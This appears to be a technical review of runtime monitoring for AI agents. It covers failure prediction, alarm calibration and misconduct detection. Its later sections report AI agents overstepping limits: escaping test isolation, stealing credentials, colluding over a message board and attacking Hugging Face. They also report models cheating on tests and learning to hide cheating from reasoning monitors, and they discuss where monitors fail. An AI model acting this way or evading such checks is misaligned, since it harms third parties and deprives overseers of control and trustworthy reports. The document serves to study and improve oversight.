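Fewer than half of the runs lasted 20 turns, so the later rows cover a different group of runs from the earlier ones. That difference doesn't fully explain the rise in AUROC, because among runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC still rose from 0.51 after the first turn to 0.60 after the tenth.

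On runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, a stronger model, within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from turn 2 to turn 20, while pooled AUROC was around 0.67. An overseer who saw only the pooled figure would think the monitor worked about as well for this model as for the Llama models.

The 17 models in LiveClawBench suggest that this is part of a pattern. More capable models tended to have a lower within-task AUROC (a rank correlation of −0.66). It was 0.83 for the weakest model, and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. This may be because weak agents fail visibly, by looping or repeating errors, while strong agents rarely do that and instead fail by misunderstanding something. The values for individual models are rough, since the data set has only 1,000 same-task pairs, or about 59 per model. But the Llama runs fit this pattern too, with an AUROC after ten turns of 0.64 for the smallest model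 and 0.57 for the largest. If the pattern holds, monitors trained on today's failures will become less useful as agents improve.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then tested other researchers' systems. They ran EarlyEval on the Qwen3-Coder runs, where its pooled AUROC reached 0.72 before the agent had done anything, which can only reflect the task. Among runs of the same task, its AUROC was 0.45 to 0.52 over the first five steps and still below 0.58 at the end.

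They also rebuilt Automata, a published monitor that represents a run as a path through a small set of states, and matched its published score on complete runs. After one turn, its within-task AUROC was 0.51. Automata's published early results used checkpoints such as "25% of the run", which have the look-ahead leakage described earlier. The AUROC was 0.63 at the 25% checkpoint, but 0.57 when the monitor was given a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of each run. The run's final length alone scored 0.61. Much of the apparent early warning therefore came from information that isn't available until the run ends.

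Their probes of the two Latent Programming Horizons models did no better, with an average within-task AUROC of 0.51 for each model over the first ten turns. A probe could recover the length of the run so far and the software project almost perfectly from the models' internal states, and both of these help to predict failure across tasks. The data for Laguna-XS.2 rule out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55, but not one of 0.53. Ruan and colleagues' experiment differed in using smaller models on games and shopping. Given the trend with capability, both results could be right.

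### When stopping a run pays

A weak signal can still be useful if mistakes do little harm. A monitor that outputs only "alarm" or "no alarm", with a recall of 50% and a false alarm rate of 20%, has an AUROC of 0.65, equal to the best figure in the Llama table. If 70 of 100 runs would succeed, an overseer who stops a run at every alarm stops 15 that would have failed and 14 that would have succeeded. The overseer avoids running the rest of those 29 but loses 14 jobs that would have been completed.

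Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested whether such a trade is ever worthwhile by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counting how many different tasks the agent solved. The alternative to stopping bad runs is to choose better which tasks to attempt. Their main allocation policy favours tasks with a high chance of success relative to the tokens they use. It first estimates each task's chance of success from another model's record on the same tasks, then updates the estimate after each attempt.

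Choosing tasks made a very large difference when the budget was small. With two million tokens, Qwen3.6-35B solved 162 of the 500 tasks under this policy and 53 when it took the tasks in turn. A policy that had every task's true success rate solved 173. These numbers call for caution because all the policies except taking turns relied on how many tokens each task used on average, taken from the complete record, which nobody has for new work.

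Stopping runs early was much less useful than choosing which tasks to run. On 250 tasks with Laguna-XS.2, the researchers used Automata to stop unpromising runs after five turns. Adding this to the allocation policy reduced the number of solved tasks by 0.6 to 4.2, too little to distinguish from zero. Stopping runs alone solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than choosing tasks alone, and no more than taking the tasks in turn.

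They then replaced Automata with simulated monitors of known quality to find how accurate a monitor must be for early stopping to help. Stopping runs after five turns began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, and about 0.93 with five million. Real monitors reach only 0.50 to 0.55 after five turns. If a monitor's mistakes fall mostly on harder tasks, the required AUROC rises to between 0.90 and 1.00. For the Qwen3-Coder runs, even a perfect monitor did not help with budgets of two to ten million tokens, but it did with 25 million. This is probably because a small budget goes to tasks the agent nearly always solves, which leaves few failing runs to stop.

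These thresholds apply when the overseer has a pool of interchangeable tasks and wants to solve as many as possible. The company with the billing job has one task and can't swap it for an easier one, so the 0.84 to 0.93 range doesn't apply to it. If an alarm only means that an engineer looks at the log before the invoices go out, a much weaker signal could be worth using.

### How far the positive results hold up

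All the encouraging results in this section come from pooling runs of different tasks. StopLoss could not compare runs of the same task because each agent attempted each test task only once.

Liang, Pan, Ruan and their colleagues tested on unseen tasks, which prevents a model from memorising which tasks are hard but not from recognising signs of difficulty in a new one. A predictor given only the bug report and the name of the software project reaches a pooled AUROC of 0.60 on unseen tasks in the SWE-agent data and 0.62 in SWE-rebench. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite an earlier study that got 0.84 on SWE-bench Verified from properties of the task alone. StopLoss's 0.64 at step 5 is lower than that 0.84. It may still come from the run, since StopLoss doesn't use the bug report, but the actions it uses usually show which project the agent is working on.

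The same doubt applies to PrefixGuard. On τ²-Bench, predicting failure from how often the same agent failed its *other* attempts at a task gives a median pooled AUROC of 0.86. PrefixGuard's phone-support example suggests that it sometimes does more than this. τ²-Bench contains several attempts at each task, so this can be checked with existing data.

FailFast is the most likely to be recognising failing runs rather than just hard tasks. It was trained on same-task pairs, and it waits until step 20, by which point even the simpler predictors for the Llama models had found some signal. When it was given only the bug report, without the recent steps, its recall at a 10% false alarm rate fell from 45.5% to 35.9%. The recent steps therefore add some information, although most of the recall remains without them, and they can also reveal that a task is hard. The hidden tests may be another reason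 for FailFast's success. During training, they measure how close each unfinished repair was to working, which gives the monitor far more information than a final verdict would. An overseer who has such tests for the live job should run them directly, as with the milestones discussed earlier.

However, waiting leaves less time to intervene. An alarm after step 20 leaves plenty of time in a coding run limited to 100 steps, but the average WebArena run lasts nine steps and would end before the alarm. The agent's stated confidence has the same weakness, since it becomes reliable only near the end of a run.

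Most of these studies also replay old logs. Replay shows exactly which runs a monitor would have stopped and how many tokens that would have saved, but not what a person would have done with the alarm, whether a hint would have rescued the run, or how much damage the stopped agent would have left behind in a half-converted database. The exception is Wang and colleagues, who restarted runs and found that the same alarms added 5.2 points with one kind of restart and 0.2 with another. A later section covers interventions that did harm even though the predictions behind them were accurate.

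An overseer considering a trained predictor can test whether it recognises failing runs or only hard tasks. They can have their own agent attempt a few hundred old tasks ten times each, in copies of the environment where mistakes do no harm, and compute AUROC within each task that has both successes and failures. With 142 such tasks, the margin of error for Laguna-XS.2 was about ±0.04. If repeated attempts are too expensive, the overseer can at least train a second predictor on the task descriptions alone. If the first predictor doesn't outperform the second, there is no evidence that it can recognise a failing run.

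## Setting an alarm with a known false alarm rate

A monitor that scores a run after every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a successful run has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold at any one check. If the monitor checks 50 times and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

Checks are rarely independent in practice, because a run that looks risky at step 30 usually still looks risky at step 31. According to *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), ten independent checks with a 5% false alarm rate each give a 40% false alarm rate for the whole run. If the checks are not independent, the rate can be anywhere from 5%, when all the false alarms occur in the same runs, to 50%, when no run has more than one. The rate per check is therefore a poor guide to the rate per run. Monitors that watch a whole system have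 the same problem. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a standard test repeated over time raised false alarms on 75% and 67% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

Retries add more checks. If the billing agent can attempt a job up to ten times, and an engineer has to respond whenever any attempt triggers an alarm, the relevant false alarm rate is the rate per job.

### The highest score of each past success

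A successful run triggers a false alarm exactly when its highest score crosses the threshold. The simplest way to correct for repeated checks is therefore to replay the monitor on past successful runs, record each run's highest score, and set the threshold near the top of those scores. This works however strongly the checks depend on each other, and it automatically accounts for long runs.

How near the top to set the threshold depends on the guarantee the overseer wants. Suppose there are 99 past successes, and the next successful run comes from the same mix of jobs. Its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 10% chance of landing in the top ten. Setting the threshold at the tenth-highest past score therefore keeps the false alarm rate to 10%. For *n* past successes and a target rate α, this *split-conformal* threshold is the ⌈(*n*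 + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of the runs' highest scores, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

The 10% false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the overseer might have collected, so the threshold from any one set can give a higher rate. Huang and colleagues set PrefixGuard's alarms this way. On τ²-Bench, all 18 trained versions of the monitor exceeded the 10% target, and the average for one warning horizon reached 13.1%. This is less worrying than 18 independent failures would be, because all 18 versions shared one set of 718 past successes and were tested on the same runs. With samples of that size, 13% is about two standard deviations above the target.

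An overseer who has only one calibration set may prefer a guarantee about that set. A *probably approximately correct* (PAC) threshold keeps the false alarm rate at or below α with confidence 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk of having drawn a misleading set. Suppose α and δ are both 0.05, and the overseer sets the threshold at the highest score among n past successful runs. This threshold is too low only if all n runs scored below the unknown score that exactly 5% of successful runs exceed. Each run has a 95% chance of doing so, so the probability that all of them do is 0.95ⁿ. That is 5.1% for 58 runs and 4.8% for 59, so the overseer needs at least 59 past successes. With α at 0.10 and the same δ, 29 are enough.

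Larger sets allow a lower threshold, and so better recall. With 100 past successes, the two methods set it here:

| Target false alarm rate | Split-conformal (holds on average) | PAC (holds with 95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5th-highest score | 2nd-highest score |
| 10% | 10th-highest score | 5th-highest score |

The past successes also have to be independent, so ten attempts at each of six tasks do not count as 60. In one of Gao's experiments, agents worked in customer-management software, and the calibration data covered only 23 independent types of task, too few even for a 10% target. The procedure therefore set the threshold at infinity, which prevented false alarms only by preventing the monitor from raising any alarm.

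### Evidence that accumulates

The highest-score rule ignores most of a run's history, so a single score of 0.9 has the same effect as ten in a row. *E-valuator* describes a method of the same name that uses a verifier's whole sequence of scores.

It begins with two hypotheses. Under the first, the sequence comes from the distribution of scores that successful runs produce. Under the second, it comes from the distribution for failing runs. After each step the monitor computes the *likelihood ratio*:

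*M*ₜ = (probability of the scores so far in a failing run) / (probability of the scores so far in a successful run)

The ratio starts at 1 and measures the accumulated evidence that the run is failing. If each new score, given the scores before it, is twice as likely in a failing run as in a successful one, the ratio doubles at each step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, passing 20 at the fifth step. A score that is more likely in a successful run lowers the ratio.

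The number 20 comes from *Ville's inequality*, which a betting game can illustrate. Suppose many gamblers each start with $1, play only fair games without borrowing, and stop if they reach $20. Their average holding stays at $1. If 6% of them reached $20, their money alone would raise the average across all the gamblers to at least $1.20, so at most 5% can ever reach $20. In general, the chance of ever reaching 1/α times the starting amount is at most α, no matter how many rounds are played.

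In successful runs, the likelihood ratio is a fair game of this kind. Suppose the verifier scores each step "bad" or "good", and bad scores make up 20% of the steps in successful runs and 40% in failing ones. A bad score then multiplies the evidence by 0.40/0.20 = 2, and a good one by 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. In a successful run the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1. Statisticians call the running product an *e-process* because it is never negative and its average in successful runs is at most 1, no matter when the overseer stops to look. An alarm that goes off when the product reaches 20 therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 1/20, or 5%, however long the run lasts.

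In failing runs, the likelihood ratio grows faster than any other e-process, as measured by the average of its logarithm, but it can still be slow. With the two-score verifier above, it typically takes about 30 steps to reach 20 in a failing run, which would be fast enough for the billing job but not for a run of nine steps.

### Estimating the ratio

Nobody knows the two distributions, so e-valuator estimates the ratio from past runs with known outcomes. For each step number, it trains a simple classifier that takes the scores so far and outputs a probability of success, *g*. With π as the share of all past runs that succeeded, the estimate is:

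*M*ₜ ≈ (1 − *g*)/*g* × π/(1 − π)

If 70% of billing jobs succeed and the classifier gives the current one a 35% chance of success, the evidence is (0.65/0.35) × (0.70/0.30) = 4.3, meaning the odds of failure are 4.3 times what they were before the run started.

Ville's inequality holds for the true ratio but may fail for an estimated one. With estimated ratios, a close variant of the 1/α threshold kept to the target false alarm rate on only two of six data sets. The full method therefore uses half of the calibration runs to train the classifiers and the other half to set a PAC threshold from the highest evidence value each successful run reached. The theory of e-processes supplies a good quantity to track, but the guarantee comes from the list of these highest values, the same kind of list the simple rule uses.

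*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 1/α threshold but changes what the monitor bets on. A program searches for combinations of simple conditions, such as repeated failed actions, that failing runs meet on most steps and successful runs meet less often. The monitor then bets that a run meets the conditions on more than 78% of its steps. Their settings imply that each step that meets the conditions raises the evidence by 6.5%, and each step that doesn't lowers it by 23%. They set α at 0.01, so the evidence has to reach 100 to raise an alarm, which takes at least 73 steps.

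On 120 software tasks that the search had not used, the monitor stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded, saving 34% of the tokens. The observed false alarm rate of 13.6% can be far above α because α covers only false alarms caused by lucky bets. Chen and colleagues separately allowed for up to 10% of successful training runs to meet the conditions more often than the level they chose for successes. With only 22 successes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 35%.

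### How well e-valuator works

The researchers tested e-valuator on three sets of maths problems and three of question-answering tasks. The agents were Aviary and OctoTools, which call tools, and Claude Sonnet 4, which reasoned step by step. A general language model or a process reward model supplied the scores. The researchers calibrated on 20% of each data set, tested on the rest, and repeated this for 50 random splits. The average false alarm rate stayed within the target on all six data sets.

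Here are the results for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several lookups, with a target false alarm rate of 40%:

| Method | False alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm when the verifier's stated chance of success falls below 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with the variant of the 1/α threshold | 41% | 84% |
| e-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Highest-score rule with a PAC threshold | 12% | 36% |

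The last two rows can't be compared fairly, because the highest-score rule stayed much further below its allowed false alarm rate. One possible reason is that a language model asked for a probability tends to write the same few round numbers, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. A target false alarm rate of 40% is also far too high for most work.

Stopping flagged runs saved some tokens but lowered accuracy. On MATH, a set of competition problems, e-valuator used 84% of the tokens and accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. The alternatives that used raw or recalibrated scores needed more than 98% of the tokens for about the same accuracy, so e-valuator had the best tradeoff, though still a poor one. Many of its alarms on MATH came after the first step. The researchers take this as a sign that the first step matters a great deal, but it could equally mean that the verifier recognises hard problems,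 since the test pooled different problems.

The runs were also short. A 200-step job would need a separate classifier for each step number, and those for later steps could be trained only on the longest past runs. In a test on MATH, 100 labelled runs were enough to keep false alarms within the target, though the results varied more than with several hundred.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) found less reason to prefer accumulated evidence. It compared e-valuator with a single calibrated threshold on maths solutions, using a newer process reward model, and on harmful conversations. On maths, e-valuator caught somewhat more failures in some settings, but the single threshold raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through a solution. On harmful content, each method had higher recall on one of the two data sets. The false alarm rate of the plain 1/α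 threshold again exceeded its target, this time at targets of 5% and 10% on solutions by Mistral-7B.

Part of the disagreement about speed may come from how delay was measured. Schirmer and colleagues averaged it only over the failures a monitor caught, so a monitor that catches additional failures late looks slower. Still, a single threshold needs less data and no classifiers, so it makes sense to start there and switch to accumulated evidence only if that catches more failures on the overseer's own past runs.

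### Probabilities that hold at every step

A false alarm guarantee doesn't require the scores to be probabilities. The highest-score rule works just as well with scores from 0 to 1,000. But an overseer who wants to weigh the downsides of stopping a run against its chance of success needs accurate probabilities. If the monitor gives a 30% chance of success at some point in many different runs, about 30% of those runs should succeed. A monitor with this property is *calibrated*, and here it has to be calibrated at every prefix, at step 20 as well as at step 180. The estimated likelihood ratio also depends on calibration, because an overconfident classifier makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

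Even when success probabilities are perfectly calibrated, using them as a cutoff can give a false alarm rate far above the one intended. *E-valuator* gives an example in which 99,000 of 100,000 runs are assigned a success probability of 0.5%, the other 1,000 are assigned 50%, and both numbers are exactly right. The first group then contains 495 successes and the second contains 500. An overseer who stops every run below 1%, hoping for a false alarm rate of 1%, stops 495 of the 995 successful runs, or about half.

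AUROC can't reveal whether probabilities are right, because it depends only on their order. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, propose a measure that can, the *Trajectory Proper Score*:

TPS = Σ *w*ₜ *S*(*F*ₜ, *Y*)

*F*ₜ is the probability of success the monitor states at step *t*, *Y* is the outcome, and the weights *w*ₜ are positive and add up to 1. In the main version, *S* is the natural logarithm of the probability the monitor gave to the actual outcome, and early steps get more weight. In a four-step run, the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the run fails, a monitor that stated 70%, 70%, 30% and 10% scores −0.92, while one that stated 95% at every step scores −3.00. As with Hathidara's training reward, the average score is highest only if the stated probability equals the true one at every step.

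This prevents a monitor from passing without distinguishing one run from another, which simpler calibration checks allow. If 70% of runs succeed, for example, a monitor that always outputs 70% is calibrated on average. Measures that first reduce a run to one number, such as its average or final confidence, can also miss errors at individual steps.

Raghu and colleagues tested the Trajectory Proper Score on 201 τ²-Bench runs by the model Gemma 4 31B, whose stated confidence was nearly always 90%, 95% or 100%. They recalibrated these numbers by fitting a curve to known outcomes. AUROC changed by only 0.01, but the Trajectory Proper Score improved by 5.67, partly because it uses a logarithm, which penalizes near-certain mistakes very heavily. Before recalibration, the model's confidence scored far worse than stating the average success rate every time. Afterwards, it scored 0.008 better. Recalibration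 had corrected the scale of the numbers, but they still carried almost no information about individual runs.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A limit on false alarms doesn't guarantee any recall, since a monitor that never raises an alarm also meets it. Gao tested monitors that read a model's internal states on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain hidden hostile instructions. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 across runs, but with its threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instructions. This can happen despite a high AUROC because a strict threshold depends on the few successful runs with the highest scores. If those runs score above most of the failures, the monitor misses most of the failures.

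An overseer who worries more about missed failures than about interruptions can instead set the threshold using past failures, so that the alarm misses at most, say, 10% of them. Schirmer and colleagues did this, and the miss rate stayed within the limit, but the false alarm rate was high when they set the limit low. Changing the threshold can't make up for scores that separate failing runs from successful ones poorly.

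The guarantee also fails under distribution shift, when new runs differ from the ones used for calibration. On AgentDojo, thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate produced false alarms on 18.7% to 20% of new cases. A case counted if any safe attempt among its ten triggered the alarm. Gao calculates that a rate this high would have about a 0.2% chance of occurring if the new cases came from the same distribution. The tasks were new, but the model and software were unchanged. Changing the model, prompt or tools could also break the guarantee, so the overseer should recalibrate after each such change.

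Even without a shift, an alarm with an overall false alarm rate of 5% can have a much higher rate for some kinds of work. At Gao's 5% setting, one comparison monitor had a false alarm rate of 2.7% overall and 14% on tasks in the messaging program Slack. The Slack figure comes from only two false alarms in 14 cases, but the risk exists wherever hard tasks get high scores. An overseer with enough data can calibrate the alarm separately for each type of task.

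All these methods need past runs with known outcomes. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) fits its monitor on healthy runs alone, so it needs no examples of failure, but somebody still has to establish which runs were healthy. If the billing agent does one job a week and 70% succeed, collecting 59 successes takes about 84 weeks, and the company will probably have changed the model more than once by then. A 10% false alarm target requires 29 successes, which take about 41 weeks to collect.

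Using the monitor can also spoil the data for its next calibration. If every alarm stops a run, the overseer only sees successes that stayed below the threshold. A new threshold based on them will be lower and stop more good runs, and the next will be lower still. Similarly, Raghu and colleagues' method for scoring unfinished runs can handle runs that hit a fixed step limit, but not runs that a monitor stopped because they looked likely to fail. The overseer can correct for this by letting a random share of flagged runs finish wherever that is safe, such as by letting the billing agent continue on a copy of the database with invoicing switched off, and giving those runs extra weight in the next calibration to represent the ones that were stopped.

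## Spotting misconduct while the agent is still working

A company that sets an alarm from past successful runs assumes that the agent behaved properly in them. Suppose the billing agent has no permission to read one of the old tables. It finds an administrator's password in a configuration file, logs in with it and copies the table anyway. Every record arrives, the monthly totals match and the invoices are correct, so the company counts the run as a success and may use it to set the threshold for its next alarm.

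*Misconduct* here means that an agent does something it has no permission to do, whether or not this helps with the task. An incompetent agent tends to leave errors, missed milestones or wrong totals, but breaking a rule may improve an agent's result. Even destructive actions can occur in runs that benchmarks score as solved.

The agent's own report is also weaker evidence for misconduct than for ordinary mistakes. An agent that misreads a date will often state its reading openly because it has no sign that the reading is wrong, but an agent that used somebody else's password may leave that out. Serious cases are also rare, which makes it harder to train a detector. PrefixGuard learned from tens of thousands of runs, while a company might know of three cases of misconduct, all different.

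### What a reviewing model reads

The usual approach is to have a second model read the run for signs of misconduct. It can read the agent's actions, the results its tools returned, and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. In the billing example, the action is a login under an administrator's name, which could be legitimate. An earlier tool result shows that the password came from a file the agent had opened for another purpose. The reasoning before the login might include "I don't have access to this table, but this password could work", which makes the intention clear.

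In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) measured how much reading an agent's reasoning helps a reviewer catch misconduct. They had GPT-4o review coding runs by an OpenAI reasoning model that had learned to cheat, for example by ending a program before its tests could run. On two common cheats, the reviewer caught 60% of cases from the actions alone and 95% when it could also read the reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also found that access to the reasoning helped substantially across a wider range of tests.

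That advantage depends on how developers train the agent. When Baker and colleagues penalised the model for reasoning that revealed cheating, it eventually learned to cheat without writing about it. A developer who trains the agent on the reviewer's verdicts can therefore teach it to hide the evidence the reviewer relies on.

### OpenAI's review of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it reviews the coding agents its staff use. A model, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each session in full, including the reasoning, and passed the more serious cases to people. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI said the system had covered tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered an alert of moderate severity, many because OpenAI's own testers had deliberately provoked bad behaviour. None triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for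 rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, where an agent secretly follows a plan of its own.

The review happens after a session ends. That may be soon enough for a short coding session whose changes nobody has used yet. But in the billing job, the review would begin 80 steps after the invoices had gone out. OpenAI said faster reviews could eventually allow checks on actions before the agent takes them.

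OpenAI put the system's coverage at 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, a figure that leaves out agents doing other kinds of work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, describes the earlier coverage as "a significant majority of internal coding agent usage". METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, each sent an employee to OpenAI for three weeks that summer to test the monitoring. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, report new vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on 21 July. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), OpenAI says it has since patched those that affect its production safeguards, but METR has not verified this.

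### Catching every case that employees report

OpenAI also said the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported through internal channels, as well as others that nobody had reported. How reassuring this is depends partly on how many cases employees reported.

Suppose employees reported *n* unrelated cases, and the monitor misses a share *m* of cases like these. The chance that it catches all *n* is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *m* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

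(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. If the monitor catches all of 30 reports, it could still be missing up to about 10% of such cases. If it catches all of 300, the bound is 1%. This is the same calculation that gave 59 past successes for a 5% false alarm rate in the previous section, and again only independent cases count.

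The bound applies only to cases that employees notice. For example, 30 of 100 cases of misconduct might be obvious, such as a deleted folder, while the other 70 leave no visible trace. Employees report the 30, and the monitor catches them all. If it catches only 14 of the other 70, its true recall is 44%, even though it caught every case that employees reported. More reports of obvious cases would tighten the bound without showing that the monitor misses most of the others.

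This matters because Mittal and colleagues found that users rated the more serious types of failure as harder to notice. OpenAI's monitor found additional cases, so it can detect some that employees miss or don't report. Nobody knows the total number of such cases, so we can't tell what share of them the monitor detects.

### A hundred bad runs in ten million

A monitor's precision falls as failures become rarer, and misconduct may be far rarer than ordinary failure. Suppose agents complete 10 million runs, 100 of which involve misconduct. The monitor has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, where a false alarm now means an alarm on a run without misconduct:

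| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No misconduct | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 10,090 | 9,989,910 | 10,000,000 |

Only one alarm in 112 is right. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, checking them all would take about 1,700 hours, or 42 working weeks. Catching every case of misconduct would add only ten true alarms. For half the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 111,000.

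A second reviewer can reduce the number of false alarms people have to check. If it reads the 10,090 flagged runs, keeps 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones, people have 181 cases to read, 81 of them real. Overall recall drops from 90% to 81%, but checking the alarms takes only 30 hours. This works only if the second reviewer doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, as it might if both are the same model or were trained on similar data.

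By this standard, OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts are few. They amount to at most one in 10,000 runs, or about seven a day, which a small team could read. But a monitor that misses most misconduct will also raise few alerts, so the low number is weak evidence about recall.

The absence of top-level alerts has the same limitation. Zero alerts in 10 million runs would put the 95% upper bound at three cases of scheming if the monitor would recognise every case, but at 300 if it would recognise only one in a hundred.

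Randomly checking runs the monitor didn't flag is a poor way to measure recall when misconduct is this rare. In the table, there are ten bad runs among almost 10 million others, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain none of them 99 times out of 100. An overseer can instead focus the checks on runs that scored just below the threshold, or plant known cases of misconduct and count how many the monitor catches. Planted cases give an estimate of recall only for the kinds of misconduct the testers thought of.

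### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent ran in an isolated environment with some of the usual safeguards switched off, but agents found ways to reach the internet and to exchange messages through a shared server that supplied software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the server as a message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test would score them.

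OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's accounts give the following sequence, in UTC:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board, and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool flags unusual network activity. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and a message board, and advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The package server fails, OpenAI rebuilds it, and testing resumes |
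| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents obtain secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 and run their first command there at 16:07 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access. Their last action is at 14:14 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual account activity at 12:03. Staff begin stopping the runs at 17:37 |
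| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and shut the agents out about 58 hours after they first obtained its secrets. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face used a language model to help sort its security alerts, and discovered the attack when several of them fitted together. The discovery seems to have come late. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises a later Hugging Face report, according to which several layers of the security system raised signals during the attack but nothing combined them into an urgent enough alarm. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

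OpenAI's alert on 19 July came eleven and a half days after agents regained access to the internet. It concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, not their attack on Hugging Face, which had ended almost six days earlier. Staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the alert. In those hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained control of one of OpenAI's computing clusters.

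Detection delay therefore includes the time until a signal appears, until someone understands it, and until the activity stops. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, OpenAI's staff had both a signal and a largely correct explanation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes that alert and the observation in May. A more sensitive monitor would not have helped, because people had already investigated the warning and decided to tolerate it.

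Stopping a run can take much longer than detecting the problem. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to another OpenAI case in which the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI ended the run two and a half hours after that.

### Reading the agents' reasoning afterwards

OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but the result comes from replaying a known incident, and OpenAI had used what it knew about the incident to improve the recall of the monitors in its review. An alert would also have helped only if the response had been different from the one in June.

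Both the reasoning and the actions were revealing. One agent wrote that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential and added, "This is arguably unauthorized." OpenAI tested its auto-review model, which checks certain tool calls before they run, on records from the incident. In each run tested, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The two results measure different things, so they can't show how much the reasoning would have added in this case.

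Some of the agents' records were unreliable. Rein argues that developers should treat everything an agent writes as untrusted, and protect the systems that record and display its work as carefully as other critical security systems. He also thinks current AI systems are relatively bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers. If that changes, a monitor that reads only the transcript will need independent evidence, such as network records that the agent cannot change.

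The reviewing model can be unreliable even when the record is sound. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. Its reviews often reflected the agent's point of view. In one run, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The first review did not make the deception clear. A second review suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

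GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it was protecting other agents, though they found no instance of this. They were reconstructing a past incident, not monitoring agents live. Better instructions improved the reviews somewhat, but a reviewer still needs information about what the person in charge permitted, or it may treat one agent's approval of another as that person's permission.

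The incident also gives an overseer a reason to read the reasoning of runs that are stuck, which simple progress metrics can identify. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, many of them probably impossible. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents that could spend more effort on reasoning were also more likely to join in. This is only one incident, and the models involved were unusually persistent.

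### METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic also monitors how its staff use its models. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* describes reviews done after the agent has acted, along with measures that can block actions in advance, such as isolated environments, checks on proposed code changes and automatic classifiers. Requiring approval before irreversible actions is one way to block actions in advance.

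Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in its previous report. It argued partly that safeguards would probably prevent such harm if the misalignment were already known or appeared only in certain contexts. It called prevention only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment were unknown and affected a model's behaviour everywhere. The rating also rests on other claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly.

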